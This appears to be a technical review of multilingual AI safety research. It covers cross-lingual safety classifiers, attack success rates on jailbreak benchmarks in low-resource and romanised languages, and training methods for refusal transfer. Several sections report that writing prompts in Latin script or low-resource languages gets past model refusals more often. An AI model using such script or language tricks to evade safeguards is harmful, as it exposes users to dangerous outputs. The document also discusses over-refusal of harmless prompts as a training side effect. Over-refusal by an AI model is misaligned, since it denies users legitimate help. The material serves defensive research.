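CREST, a safety classifier from Repello AI, is an attempt to use similarity between languages to reduce the training data needed. Bansal and Mishra built it on XLM-R, a model pretrained on ordinary text in 100 languages. They trained the classifier to label prompts safe or unsafe in 13 of those languages and expected it to work in the other 87.

To choose the 13, they translated the MultiJail prompts into all 100 languages and ran them through XLM-R. They averaged each language's vectors into a single point and used k-means clustering to sort the points into eight groups. K-means assigns each point to the nearest group centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the groups stop changing.

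| Group | Some of its members | Training languages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | French, Italian, Galician, Basque | Spanish |
| 2 | Dutch, Icelandic, Afrikaans, Welsh | English, German |
| 3 | Polish, Slovenian, Latvian, Hungarian, Uzbek | Russian, Czech, Finnish |
| 4 | Bengali, Marathi, Sinhala, Telugu, Kannada | Hindi, Tamil |
| 5 | Japanese, Korean, Thai, Burmese, Malay | Chinese, Vietnamese |
| 6 | Persian, Pashto, Georgian, Turkish, Kazakh | Arabic |
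| 7 | Hausa, Somali, Amharic, Xhosa | Swahili |
| 8 | Indonesian, Javanese, Esperanto | Filipino |

The groups follow geography at least as much as family or script. Group 4 combines Indo-Aryan and Dravidian languages written in many scripts. The Turkic languages are split between group 3 (Uzbek, Kyrgyz and Uyghur) and group 6 (Turkish, Kazakh and Azerbaijani). Malay and Indonesian are in different groups, although they are closely related and both use Latin letters.

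Bansal and Mishra translated about 30,000 English training examples into 12 other languages to train their classifier. They tested it on translations of six English test sets, including in 11 low-resource languages outside the training data. The larger version averaged an F1 of 84.8 in the unseen languages, close to its 86.3 in English.

The average is hard to interpret because four of the six test sets contain only unsafe prompts, and a classifier that flags everything scores 100 on those sets. The next table therefore adds an average, calculated from the published scores, for the two sets that also contain harmless prompts.

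| Unseen language | Near relative in training | Shares its script | F1, all six sets | F1, two mixed sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galician | Spanish | Yes | 86.1 | 80.8 |
| Slovenian | Czech | Yes | 86.3 | 79.4 |
| Javanese | Filipino | Yes | 86.3 | 78.5 |
| Georgian | None | – | 85.0 | 78.4 |
| Marathi | Hindi | Yes | 85.6 | 78.0 |
| Afrikaans | German | Yes | 84.0 | 77.6 |
| Sinhala | Hindi | No | 84.1 | 77.5 |
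| Pashto | None (distantly Hindi) | No | 83.7 | 77.1 |
| Icelandic | German | Yes | 82.6 | 76.2 |
| Hausa | None (distantly Arabic) | No | 83.9 | 74.9 |
| Thai | None | – | 84.7 | 74.2 |

On the mixed sets, the six languages with a near relative in the same script average 78.4, and the other five average 76.4. This two-point benefit is small, and individual scores don't follow the pattern closely. Georgian shares neither a family nor a script with any training language, but it scored higher than Afrikaans and Icelandic.

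### Hindi, Kannada, Sindhi and Chinese

Bansal and Mishra also trained classifiers on one language each and tested them all on 15 Indic languages. The classifier trained on Hindi had an average F1 of 85.6, compared with 84.8 for the one trained on Kannada and 78.0 for the one trained on Sindhi.

Kannada came within a point of Hindi, although most of group 4 is Indo-Aryan, like Hindi, and Kannada is Dravidian and has its own script. Sindhi, which is also Indo-Aryan but had the least text of any source, was about seven points behind. In the European matrix, too, the strength of the source language mattered more than which languages it was related to.

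The Sindhi classifier learned its task, scoring 85.6 in Sindhi. But the classifier trained on Hindi scored 86.1 in Sindhi, so Sindhi data brought no advantage even there. In Assamese, the classifier trained on Assamese scored 84.7 and the one trained on Hindi scored 83.9. For this kind of classifier, a developer who already had Hindi data would gain almost nothing by replacing it with data in either smaller language. Bansal and Mishra didn't report what happens when Sindhi or Assamese data is added to the Hindi data.

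To see whether the groups matter, they trained on Hindi, Chinese or both, and tested on six languages from each group. The table again separates the test sets by whether they contain harmless prompts.

| Test languages | Training data | All six sets | Four unsafe-only sets | Two mixed sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indic | Hindi | 86.3 | 91.0 | 76.8 |
| Indic | Chinese | 82.7 | 86.2 | 75.7 |
| Indic | Both | 87.6 | 93.8 | 75.3 |
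| East and Southeast Asian | Chinese | 85.8 | 89.2 | 79.2 |
| East and Southeast Asian | Hindi | 85.1 | 88.4 | 78.3 |
| East and Southeast Asian | Both | 87.4 | 92.5 | 77.0 |

Each language was the better source for its own group, by 3.6 points for Hindi and 0.8 for Chinese. On the mixed sets, the advantage was about one point in both groups.

Bansal and Mishra conclude that Hindi and Chinese complement each other, because training on both gave the highest average. The gain comes entirely from the unsafe-only sets. On the mixed sets, the combination scored lower than the better single language in both groups. This pattern suggests that adding the second language mainly made the classifier more likely to flag prompts. A chat model with the same change would give fewer harmful answers but over-refuse more.

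### How much the clustering contributes

The obvious control for CREST would be another classifier trained on 13 random languages, or on the 13 with the most text. Bansal and Mishra report neither. They compare CREST with classifiers from other companies and researchers, which differ in size and training data as well as in languages. Since using a source language from the wrong group lowered performance by only one to four points, 13 random languages might do nearly as well.

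The number of groups is also doubtful. Bansal and Mishra write that they chose eight because it gave "maximal inertia". Inertia measures how far the languages lie from the centres of their groups:

inertia = Σₗ ‖μₗ − c(l)‖²

Here μₗ is the average vector of language l and c(l) is the centre of its group. Lower inertia means tighter groups. The lowest achievable inertia never rises as the number of groups grows, and it reaches zero when every language has its own group. Maximising it would therefore favour a single group. The intended rule may have been the usual one, which is to stop adding groups once inertia falls only slowly, but the paper doesn't show that this gives eight groups.

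Bansal and Mishra acknowledge that relying on translated tests is a further weakness. The training data outside English is also machine-translated, so the classifier may do better on translated prompts than on real ones. On IndicSafe, a set written for South Asian settings, the larger version scored 81.8 on the original prompts and 84.9 on their English translations. On Cultural Kaleidoscope, which is also built around local cultures, it scored only 56.8. Every prompt in that set counts as harmful, so this score means the classifier caught about 40% of them.

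Safety classification may still transfer widely. CREST, a classifier trained on 13 languages, transferred to Georgian and Javanese, at least on translated prompts. But XLM-R had already been trained on text in both, and none of the unseen languages tested individually is Turkic or written in the Amharic script. CREST supports wide transfer more strongly than it supports using these groups to choose training languages.

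### The same language in another script

Many people don't write their language in its official script. *The Invisible Gap* (2026) cites a collection of patients' WhatsApp messages in which 83% of the Hindi and 73% of the Telugu were in Latin letters. Comparing romanised text with the same text in its official script comes close to isolating the effect of script, because the words stay the same. But models have probably seen less romanised Hindi than Hindi in Devanagari, and romanised spelling varies.

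The cleanest training experiment is in Bangla. For *BanglaShield*, Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues (2026) prepared 10,245 prompts in Bangla script, in Latin letters and in Bangla mixed with words from English, Hindi or Urdu. They trained a small classifier on one form at a time to sort prompts into four levels of severity. The table gives the classifier's F1, averaged over the four levels.

| Training data | Bangla script | Mixed with other languages | Romanised |
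|---|---|---|---|
| Bangla script | 87.2 | 76.3 | 39.4 |
| Mixed | 81.2 | 85.9 | 42.9 |
| Romanised | 44.7 | 34.6 | 80.2 |
| All three | 87.8 | 88.3 | 84.4 |

Changing the script lowered scores far more than replacing about 40% of the words did. The drop was also far larger than the one Bansal and Mishra found when moving from Chinese to Indic languages, though the four-way task makes the scores hard to compare. The underlying model had learned from romanised Indian text before this training, so familiarity with Latin letters isn't enough to prevent the drop.

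Adding the other forms to the training data removed most of the loss without lowering the score in Bangla script. This should take less work than adding a language, since software can transliterate examples the developer already has. Kabir and colleagues romanised their prompts with software and didn't check them by hand, so the result may not hold fully for the spellings people actually use.

The effect on chat models was smaller. Across six models, appropriate answers fell from 78.3% in Bangla script to 68.0% in romanised Bangla, while average harmful compliance changed little, from 35.8% to 34.0%. Harmful compliance rose by about five points on average in Gemma 4, Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, but fell by about 16 points in Command A+ and TigerLLM.

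On prompts that were merely offensive and deserved an answer, Command A+ responded appropriately 71.0% of the time in Bangla script and 25.2% in Latin letters. TigerLLM fell from 75.8% to 32.8%. Kabir and colleagues take these drops as a sign that the two models couldn't understand the romanised text, so the models probably did not become more careful in Latin letters.

Nawal and colleagues found a larger effect when they measured how often models fetched a harmful web page. Romanising the requests raised the average rate across four commercial models from 43.4% to 69.7% in Hindi and from 43.9% to 74.4% in Chinese. The romanised rates are close to the same models' 73.3% in Igbo, which normally uses Latin letters. Sharing a script with English evidently doesn't give a language the same protection as English. The Hindi requests used a technical transliteration scheme that differs from casual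 typing, and the experiment counted pages fetched, not harmful answers.

Two other tests seem to conflict, but neither measures harmful answers well. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) found that small open models refused much less often when prompts in Korean, Hindi, Chinese or Arabic were written in Latin letters. They counted every answer that wasn't a refusal, even a confused one, as a successful attack. Their results for languages already in Latin script also look suspect. In Yoruba, Qwen2.5's rate fell from 75% to zero after a conversion that should have changed little beyond the accents.

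*IndicJR* (Pattnayak and Chowdhuri, 2026) reports the opposite effect in 12 South Asian languages, where attack success fell from 75.5% to 41.6% after romanisation. Most of its prompts placed harmless Wikipedia text inside instructions that resemble an attack. The models had to answer in a fixed format, and a malformed answer counted as an abstention, so a model that failed to follow the prompt could look safer. Without the required format, the models almost never refused.

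The script problem extends beyond refusal. *Script Gap* (2025) tested how well models sort medical messages by urgency, and they did 8.6% worse on romanised Indian languages. Their reasoning often showed that they had understood the symptoms, but they still chose the wrong category. More safety data in the official script may not fix this kind of weakness.

Romanised Hindi or Bangla is therefore best treated as a separate target with its own test. The classifiers used to score such tests may need checking first. Kabir and colleagues found that PolyGuard missed 32.7% of unsafe prompts in Bangla script and 60.4% in Latin letters. Errors also occur in official scripts. In *Unseen Harm*, Kara-Isitt and Khosla (2026) had five general-purpose models label the same content in Urdu script and in English translation. The models labelled between 2.4% and 9.9% of it as normal in Urdu but flagged it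 in English.

### From classifiers to chat models

Both training experiments here, in CREST and in Bangla, used classifiers. A classifier only has to detect harm and output a label, which is the same in every language. A chat model also has to act on what it detects and write a refusal, usually in the user's language. Aziz and colleagues' results showed that a model can detect harm in a low-resource language and still answer the request.

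Training results for chat models are less encouraging than those for CREST. Miao and colleagues conclude that safety data in high-resource languages contains useful knowledge that does not reliably transfer to other languages without some data in them. CREST scored the same in Slovenian as in English without any Slovenian training data, while the 70B Llama model in the European experiment still had an ASR of 19.8% in Slovenian after training on English refusals. The comparison is loose, because CREST was also trained on Czech and Russian.

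Across the six models and three forms of Bangla, Kabir and colleagues still found a correlation of 0.84 between how well a model classified prompts and how often it responded appropriately. A classifier experiment can therefore help a developer rule out source languages. If training data in one language doesn't help a classifier recognise harm in another, it is unlikely to teach a chat model to refuse harmful requests there. A good classifier result is a reason to test the source language in the chat model before relying on it.

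## Low-resource languages and data of their own

A developer who wants to protect speakers of Nepali or Igbo can buy refusal data in that language, or buy more in languages the model knows better and rely on transfer. In 2024, neither approach seemed to help much in low-resource languages. But in newer experiments, data in other languages can provide much of the protection, and a small amount of the language's own data often adds to it. Languages that a model barely understands are still difficult, partly because it is hard to tell whether training has made the model safer in them.

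### The 2024 result

In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) trained the base Llama 2 7B model, which had no safety training, on safety data in ten languages. Five were high-resource (English, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French) and five were low-resource (Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Mongolian and Urdu). They machine-translated an English dataset into the other nine languages.

They tried supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the language model to produce answers that a separate reward model scores highly. They also tested Meta's own chat version of Llama 2. The table shows the share of relevant answers that were harmful, before and after training.

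| Training | High-resource | Fall | Low-resource | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on ten languages | 77.4% → 57.4% | 20.0 | 80.4% → 70.6% | 9.8 |
| RLHF on ten languages | 77.4% → 66.0% | 11.4 | 80.4% → 78.0% | 2.4 |
| Meta's chat version | 77.4% → 35.6% | 41.8 | 80.4% → 57.0% | 23.4 |

The paper reports high-resource falls of 23.0, 14.4 and 44.8 points, but the authors appear to have subtracted from the low-resource starting rate. The text also puts the low-resource gain from SFT at under 7 points, although the paper's own rates give 9.8. With either set of figures, low-resource languages gained about half as much as high-resource languages, or less.

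The low-resource result is even weaker as a share of all prompts. The harmful rate counts only relevant answers, and most of the model's answers were irrelevant. SFT raised the share of relevant answers in low-resource languages from 24.8% to 28.2%. Multiplying the average harmful rate by the average share of relevant answers gives a rough attack success rate (ASR) of 20% both before and after training. In high-resource languages, the same calculation gives a fall from about 26% to 22%.

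Shen and colleagues argued that the gap between high- and low-resource languages had to come from how little low-resource text the model saw in pretraining, because the base model was about equally harmful in both groups and the safety data was balanced across languages. Their reward model's accuracy supports this. The model picked the better of two answers 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages but only 49.4% in low-resource ones, which is no better than guessing.

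Poor translation could have had the same effect, because a reward model can't learn to score refusals higher in Kamba if the Kamba text is garbled. When the researchers repeated the SFT on ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with extra multilingual pretraining, the harmful rate was 2.4 points lower in both groups, so the gap between them stayed at 13.2 points.

They also trained on one language at a time. In that model, data in a high-resource language helped only high-resource languages, and data in a low-resource language helped neither group, not even that language itself.

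### Leaving a language out

The newer experiments start from models that already follow instructions in many languages and refuse reliably in English. Miao and colleagues used Gemma-2-9B to test whether such a model needs data in every language. They left one language at a time out of their training mix, always keeping English, and tested the model in the missing language. As in their other experiments, they updated only the English safety pathways.

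The table shows the ASR before and after this training. The last column gives the ASR after training on the full mix, where the paper reports it.

| Held-out language | AdvBench-x | MultiJail | MultiJail, with own data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 4.8% → 1.4% | 13.0% → 7.3% | 4.1% |
| Korean | 4.8% → 0.6% | 10.2% → 1.9% | 1.6% |
| Afrikaans | 2.7% → 0.2% | 4.4% → 2.9% | – |
| Hungarian | 2.1% → 0.6% | 9.2% → 4.4% | – |
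| Nepali | 3.9% → 0.6% | 13.7% → 2.9% | – |
| Average | 3.7% → 0.7% | 10.1% → 3.9% | – |

Refusal data in other languages gave Korean almost all the protection it got from the full mix, and Bengali about two thirds. Out of 315 prompts, the model gave 23 harmful answers in Bengali without Bengali data and 13 with the full mix. In Korean, it gave six without Korean data and five with the full mix. Bengali data was probably worth buying for this model, while Korean data added very little.

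Miao and colleagues suggest that languages with little pretraining text, such as Nepali, may depend more on data of their own, but their held-out results don't fit this well. The Nepali attack success rate on MultiJail fell by 79% without Nepali training data, while the Bengali rate fell by only 44% without Bengali data. Nepali and Bengali are both Indo-Aryan, and each was in the training mix when the other was held out. Korean had no related language in the mix, and its attack success rate fell by 81%.

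Elsewhere in the paper, Gemma's starting ASR in Bengali is 20.3%, not 13.0%. The starting rates there match, to two decimal places, those already reported by Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) in *MPO*, so the researchers probably reused them. Zhao and colleagues count irrelevant answers as successful attacks, which raises the rates. The held-out experiment seems to have its own baseline, so comparing its before and after rates is safer than comparing rates across the paper's tables.

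Gemma was also the easiest of the three models to protect, and the researchers report the held-out experiment only for Gemma. Other models may need more than English data, since Qwen3-8B's MultiJail ASR was nearly three times as high after training on English alone as after training on the full mix.

The mix included the test languages, so the Qwen3 result could mean that each language needs its own data, or only that English data needs to be combined with data in other languages. If the English set was just the English part of the mix, it was also much smaller, which is a third possible explanation. Repeating the held-out experiment on Qwen3 would separate the first two, and a developer would learn more from that than from another round on Gemma.

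### A few examples to set a threshold

Aziz and colleagues used a language's own examples for a narrower purpose. Harmful prompts in low-resource languages score lower on the harmfulness direction computed from high-resource languages, so a threshold that works for German misses many harmful prompts in Khmer.

To reset the threshold, they took a few harmful and a few harmless prompts in the target language and chose the value that best separated them. One or two of each were often enough to improve the classification of new prompts. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the typical harmless prompt in the second language scored 0.6 and the typical harmful one 3.4. Using one of each would move the threshold from 3.9 to about 2.0, and the typical harmful prompt would then be classified correctly.

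The researchers also tried computing the direction from the same few examples, but with so little data, this usually worked worse than keeping the high-resource direction and adjusting only the threshold. Developers can therefore use data from high-resource languages to learn the direction that represents harm, then use a few local examples to set the threshold.

Training examples in one low-resource language often improved a classifier's performance in another. The researchers trained the classifier on data in high-resource languages plus examples in one of six low-resource languages, then tested it in all six. The table shows the average F1.

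| Model | Tested in the same language | Tested in the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.912 | 0.908 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.843 | 0.792 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.804 | 0.628 |

Which of the six languages the examples came from hardly mattered for Gemma but mattered a lot for Llama. Across the three models, Aziz and colleagues found no stable pattern by language family or script. Swahili scored 0.97 to 0.98 in Gemma with examples from nearly any of the languages, while Burmese scored poorly in Llama with examples from most of them. Transfer between Swahili and Yoruba, the only related pair, varied widely between models. Six languages are too few to rule out an effect of language family, but a developer couldn't have used family to choose well in this study.

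To change the model's answers, the researchers added the harmfulness direction whenever the classifier flagged a prompt. The next table shows the refusal rate on harmful prompts minus the rate on harmless ones, averaged over the six languages. The last column shows the results when the researchers added 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language.

| Model | Unmodified | High-resource data only | With 64 target-language examples |
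|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |

For Qwen and Gemma, most of the improvement came from the high-resource data. For Llama, that data alone made results worse, but adding the 64 local examples produced a net improvement. At two minutes each, a native speaker could check all 64 in a little over two hours, which is little enough work to repeat for many languages, including those where nobody would pay for thousands of translated refusals.

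The method has limits. With the local examples, average refusals of harmless prompts rose from 10.1% to 12.7%. These prompts were ordinary instructions, which are easier to tell from harmful requests than the look-alikes that Balani and Panda used. Qwen also still refused only 32.2% of harmful prompts in Amharic. The classifier had flagged 83.6% of them, but the model answered most of the flagged ones, so giving the classifier more Amharic examples would do little to fix the problem.

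This method doesn't change any weights, so it doesn't show what 64 examples would achieve as training data. But it suggests that a developer should include some harmless prompts in any small local set, because they can't set a threshold from harmful prompts alone.

### Three ways to stretch scarce data

Other methods do retrain the model but try to get more out of each translated example. Bu and colleagues compared three of them on Qwen2.5-7B, including their own. The table gives average ASRs on MultiJail for five languages in the training data (English, Chinese, Arabic, Bengali and Swahili) and five outside it (Korean, Italian, Javanese, Thai and Vietnamese). Ordinary DPO used English data only.

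| Training | Needed in each target language | Training languages | Unseen languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 17.3% | 8.1% |
| DPO | Nothing | 10.5% | 3.6% |
| Self-distillation | Prompts and answers | 16.9% | 8.4% |
| MPO | Prompts, refusals and harmful answers | 4.2% | 3.6% |
| DPO with consistency loss | Prompts | 0.7% | 0.5% |

The consistency loss is their own method, and they warn that competing methods may do worse here than in the original papers because every method had to use the same training data. The unseen languages were also fairly safe to begin with. The least safe of them, Javanese, started at 10.2%, compared with 33.0% for Bengali and 30.8% for Swahili.

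#### MPO

MPO, short for multilingual reward gap optimization, starts from the observation that a safe model finds a refusal much more probable than a harmful answer, and that this gap is small in low-resource languages. Zhao and colleagues define the reward gap as

RG = (1/|y⁺|) log π(y⁺ | x) − (1/|y⁻|) log π(y⁻ | x)

where y⁺ is the refusal, y⁻ the harmful answer, π the probability the model gives each of them after the prompt x, and |y| the length in tokens. Dividing by length matters because harmful answers tend to be longer, and longer texts are less probable.

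In Llama-3.1-8B, the average gap was 1.58 in English and 0.05 in Swahili. The gap is logarithmic, so a typical token of the refusal was about 4.9 times (e^1.58) as probable as a typical token of the harmful answer in English, but only 1.05 times as probable in Swahili. The ASR on the same prompts was 9% in English and 57% in Swahili.

MPO trains the model to copy the English gap. For each translated example it minimises

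(β · RG_target − RG_English)² + ‖h − h₀‖²

The English gap is computed with a frozen copy of the model, so the target stays fixed during training. The second term preserves the model's English abilities by keeping its internal state for English prompts, h, close to the original value, h₀. With β = 1 and the average gaps above, the first term starts at (0.05 − 1.58)² = 2.34 and reaches zero when the Swahili gap equals the English one. DPO has no such stopping point because its loss keeps falling as the gap grows.

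Zhao and colleagues used 100 preference pairs per language, translated with Google Translate. How much these pairs helped depended on the loss. On MultiJail, MPO cut Llama's average ASR from 31.9% to 6.0%, while DPO cut it to 14.7% with the same multilingual data. The difference was largest in Swahili, where MPO cut the ASR from 37.8% to 10.8% and DPO cut it only to 37.1%.

When the researchers raised the number of pairs from 100 to 400 per language, every method showed diminishing returns, and some methods other than MPO got worse. MPO also kept its lead whether the translations came from weaker or stronger models. For a method like MPO, a developer would do better to cover more languages than to collect more examples in each.

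The method needs a good gap to copy. When the researchers used the Swahili gap as the goal instead of the English one, Llama's average ASR rose to 44.5%, higher than before the method was applied. But copying another language can work better than copying English. For Qwen2.5, which is strong in both English and Chinese, copying the Chinese gap gave an ASR of 30.3%, compared with 35.6% for the English gap.

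Zhao and colleagues don't report results for languages left out of training. In Bu and colleagues' comparison, MPO did no better than English-only DPO in the unseen languages, at 3.6% for both. The translated pairs helped in the languages they were written in but don't seem to have improved refusal in other languages.

#### The consistency loss

Bu and colleagues' method needs no answers in the target language. The model learns to refuse from English examples, and an extra training term makes its internal states more similar across translations of the same prompt, so that refusal transfers to the other languages.

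For each prompt, the researchers pass the states through a small trained projection, scale the resulting vectors to length 1 and stack them into a matrix with one column per language. They then compute the matrix's singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, which measure how much of the matrix lies along each of several perpendicular directions. If all the vectors are parallel, σ₁ takes everything and the rest are zero. The loss is

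L = −log [exp(σ₁/τ) / Σⱼ exp(σⱼ/τ)]

where τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss favours σ₁. With two languages whose vectors have a cosine similarity of c, the singular values are √(1 + c) and √(1 − c). At τ = 1, the loss is 0.69 when the vectors are perpendicular, 0.43 when c = 0.6 and 0.22 when they are parallel.

The training set had 2,835 English examples from PKU-SafeRLHF, and GPT-4o translated their prompts into nine other languages. The next table shows the share of Qwen2.5-7B's answers that a judge rated safe on 180 held-out prompts from the same dataset.

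| Language | Untrained | English-only DPO | With consistency loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93.3% | 99.4% | 99.4% |
| Bengali | 53.3% | 70.6% | 95.0% |
| Urdu | 33.9% | 50.6% | 92.8% |
| Pashto | 21.1% | 30.0% | 91.1% |
| Kurdish | 12.2% | 17.2% | 97.2% |
| Swahili | 6.1% | 7.2% | 92.8% |

English refusals alone helped least in the languages where the model was weakest. Adding translated prompts brought every language above 90%. A language can need help in one model and not in another. Gemma-2-9B started at 94.4% in Swahili but 18.9% in Kurdish, and the method raised Kurdish to 95.0%.

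General ability suffered little. On MMMLU-lite, a multilingual set of multiple-choice questions, Qwen's accuracy fell by 2.5 points and Gemma's rose by 5.4. Applying the loss in the middle layers instead of the last one preserved more of Qwen's multilingual ability but improved safety less.

If these results hold up elsewhere, translated prompts are the cheapest useful data to buy in a low-resource language. Prompts are shorter than answers, and nobody has to translate or review harmful answers.

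#### Self-distillation

In self-distillation, a model answers prompts in a language it handles well, a translation model translates the answers into the target language, and the original model trains on the result. SDRRL, the version in both comparisons, also mixes languages, for example by pairing an English prompt with a Swahili answer. SDRRL needs translated prompts and answers but no harmful answers.

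The results conflict. Zhao and colleagues found that it cut Llama's average ASR on MultiJail from 31.9% to 12.4%, slightly better than DPO. In Bu and colleagues' test, it barely changed Qwen's ASR and raised Gemma's from 4.4% to 20.2% in the training languages and from 4.1% to 28.9% in the unseen ones. It also cut Qwen's accuracy on MMLU, an English knowledge test, from 76.4% to 31.6%, which suggests something went badly wrong in training. The method may work with better data, but it is the riskiest of the three for a developer who can't afford to run it twice.

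### When a model barely knows the language

Qwen2.5-7B's Swahili is so poor that its safety scores are nearly meaningless on their own. The table shows three measurements of the model before and after MPO. Bu and colleagues trained their own copy, so the last column includes results from two different trained models.

| Test in Swahili | Untrained | After MPO |
|---|---|---|
| MultiJail ASR, Zhao and colleagues | 98.1% | 92.4% |
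| MultiJail ASR, Bu and colleagues | 30.8% | 0.3% |
| Safe answers on PKU-SafeRLHF, Bu and colleagues | 6.1% | 4.4% |

The first two rows use the same prompts. Zhao and colleagues count anything short of a meaningful refusal as a successful attack, and they note that Qwen's Swahili answers are often unrelated to the prompt. The other two rows come from a single trained model, which was almost never harmful on one test and almost never safe on the other, so a developer who saw only the 0.3% would think the problem was solved. The most likely explanation is that most of the model's Swahili answers were unusable and the two judges treated them differently.

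The consistency loss did well on both tests, with 92.8% safe answers and an ASR of 0.6%, so the model was probably refusing rather than rambling. But a model that can't follow Swahili could get the same scores by refusing nearly every Swahili prompt, and multiple-choice accuracy can't rule that out. Before trusting the result, a developer should measure how often the model refuses harmless Swahili prompts, including some that look dangerous.

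Most of the evidence about training for African languages also comes from Swahili. It is the only African language in the three-method comparison and in Miao and colleagues' main results, apart from Afrikaans, a close relative of Dutch. Aziz and colleagues cover Amharic and Yoruba, but for steering instead of training. For Hausa, Igbo and Kamba, the training evidence here is the Llama 2 experiment from 2024, which had discouraging results. Refusal in Igala was weak on the LSR benchmark, but a benchmark can't show which data would strengthen it. Swahili has far more speakers and text than Igala, so training would probably work less well in Igala than the Swahili results suggest.

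### When own-language data pays

Zhao and colleagues blame Qwen's poor results on its weak command of Bengali and Swahili, much as Shen and colleagues blamed pretraining. Zhao and colleagues also tested the models' abilities, so their explanation can be checked. The table shows each model's conversation score (out of 10), its accuracy on a multiple-choice knowledge test (where guessing gives 25%) and on school mathematics, and its MultiJail ASR before and after MPO.

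| Model and language | Conversation | Knowledge | Mathematics | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, Swahili | 6.15 | 52.4% | 75.2% | 14.6% → 7.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B, Bengali | 5.66 | 49.9% | 66.0% | 20.3% → 16.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Bengali | 4.49 | 43.2% | 35.2% | 73.0% → 53.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Swahili | 3.98 | 40.6% | 40.8% | 37.8% → 10.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Bengali | 3.98 | 41.4% | 12.4% | 49.5% → 12.4% |
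| Qwen2.5-7B, Swahili | 2.37 | 31.5% | 6.4% | 98.1% → 92.4% |

The explanation fits Swahili, where Qwen is close to guessing on the knowledge test and solves almost no mathematics problems. It doesn't fit Bengali, where Qwen beats Llama on all three ability tests but still had more than four times Llama's ASR after MPO. Very low ability in a language seems to block safety training, but moderate ability doesn't guarantee that the training works.

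A developer can therefore use ability tests to identify languages where refusal data is unlikely to help, but not to predict where it will. If a model scores near chance in a language and most of its answers are off topic, refusal data is a poor place to start because it may only teach the model to refuse everything. The model first needs more ordinary text in the language, and the ALMA result suggests that a modest amount won't be enough. Until then, the developer shouldn't read a low ASR in that language as protection.

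Where the model can hold a conversation in the language, data in other languages should come first, since the held-out experiment shows that it can provide most of the improvement in refusal. CREST similarly found that classifiers gained little or nothing from Sindhi and Assamese data compared with Hindi data. The budget for the language itself can then start with a few dozen checked prompts, half of them harmless, to measure which harmful requests still get through. Llama's results with 64 examples and Gemma's in Bengali show that paying for more data in the language can be worthwhile, though Gemma's results in Korean show that it sometimes isn't.

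## Predicting transfer before paying for translation

Data in other languages can provide much of a target language's protection, but a developer still has to find out which languages to buy data in. A full transfer matrix would show this. For 100 languages, it takes 100 training runs and produces 10,000 source-target results. At 300 prompts per result, a judge has to grade three million answers. The computing may be affordable. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) needed about a day to train each of their 8B models, so 100 runs would take about 100 days of machine time. The bigger obstacle is that the developer would first have to buy refusal data in all 100 languages, the expense the matrix was supposed to avoid.

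Researchers have therefore looked for cheaper measurements that rise and fall with transfer. The table lists the main candidates and what each one requires.

| Predictor | Input for each language | Needs the model's internal states | Needs earlier transfer results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence retrieval | A few hundred translated sentences | Yes | No |
| Cosine gap | About 1,000 translated sentences | Yes | No |
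| Nearest-neighbour ranking | Any text, even 25 examples | Yes | No |
| Language distance | An entry in a linguistic database | No | No |
| Trained ranker | An entry in a linguistic database | No | Yes |
| Agreement of safety gradients | A small set of refusal data | Yes | No |

Most of the evidence for these predictors comes from tasks such as labelling parts of speech, which have little to do with safety.

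### Matching translated sentences

Li and colleagues come closest to testing a predictor on safety training. They trained models with DPO on 24,576 English pairs, each with a toxic and a non-toxic continuation of the same text. They then gave the models toxic openings in 17 languages and sampled 25 continuations of each. In mGPT, a small multilingual model, the share of openings with at least one toxic continuation fell from 46.8% to 3.9%, averaged over the 17 languages.

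To predict which languages would benefit most, they used 200 toxic openings that exist in translation. For each translated opening, they found the English opening with the most similar internal state in the model and checked whether it was the correct translation. The share of correct matches, averaged over the model's layers, correlated at 0.73 with the percentage fall in toxicity, which accounts for a little over half of the variation between languages. With only 17 languages, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.9.

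Li and colleagues found 36 neurons, out of 196,608, that each promote toxic words in several languages. Turning them down cut average toxicity across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032 on a scale from 0 to 1. How strongly these neurons respond depends on the model's internal state, so English training should suppress them in any language whose sentences produce states similar to the English ones.

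The Romance and Germanic languages had the highest retrieval accuracy and the largest falls in toxicity. Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech had the smallest falls, and also the least text in mGPT's training data. Retrieval accuracy may therefore partly measure how much text in a language the model was trained on. None of the 17 languages is low-resource, because the toxicity scorer didn't support any low-resource languages.

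The source language was always English, so retrieval accuracy indicates where English data will fall short, but not which other source language would do better. The correlation also may not hold for refusal, because producing a cleaner continuation is a different task from declining a request. Li and colleagues contrast their result with earlier findings that refusal of malicious instructions transferred poorly.

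### The cosine gap

Sentence vectors can look similar for an uninteresting reason. In many models, all of them point in roughly the same direction, so even unrelated sentences have a high cosine similarity. The cosine gap corrects for this by subtracting the average similarity of all sentence pairs, matched or not:

gap = (1/N) Σᵢ sᵢ · tᵢ − (1/N²) Σᵢ Σⱼ sᵢ · tⱼ

Here sᵢ is the vector of the i-th sentence in the source language, tᵢ is the vector of its translation, and N is the number of sentences. All vectors have length 1. In this example, a developer uses two sentences to compare two target languages with the same source language.

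| Similarity | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence 1 and its translation | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Sentence 2 and its translation | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Sentence 1 and the translation of sentence 2 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Sentence 2 and the translation of sentence 1 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Average of the matched pairs | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Average of all four pairs | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Cosine gap | 0.05 | 0.01 |

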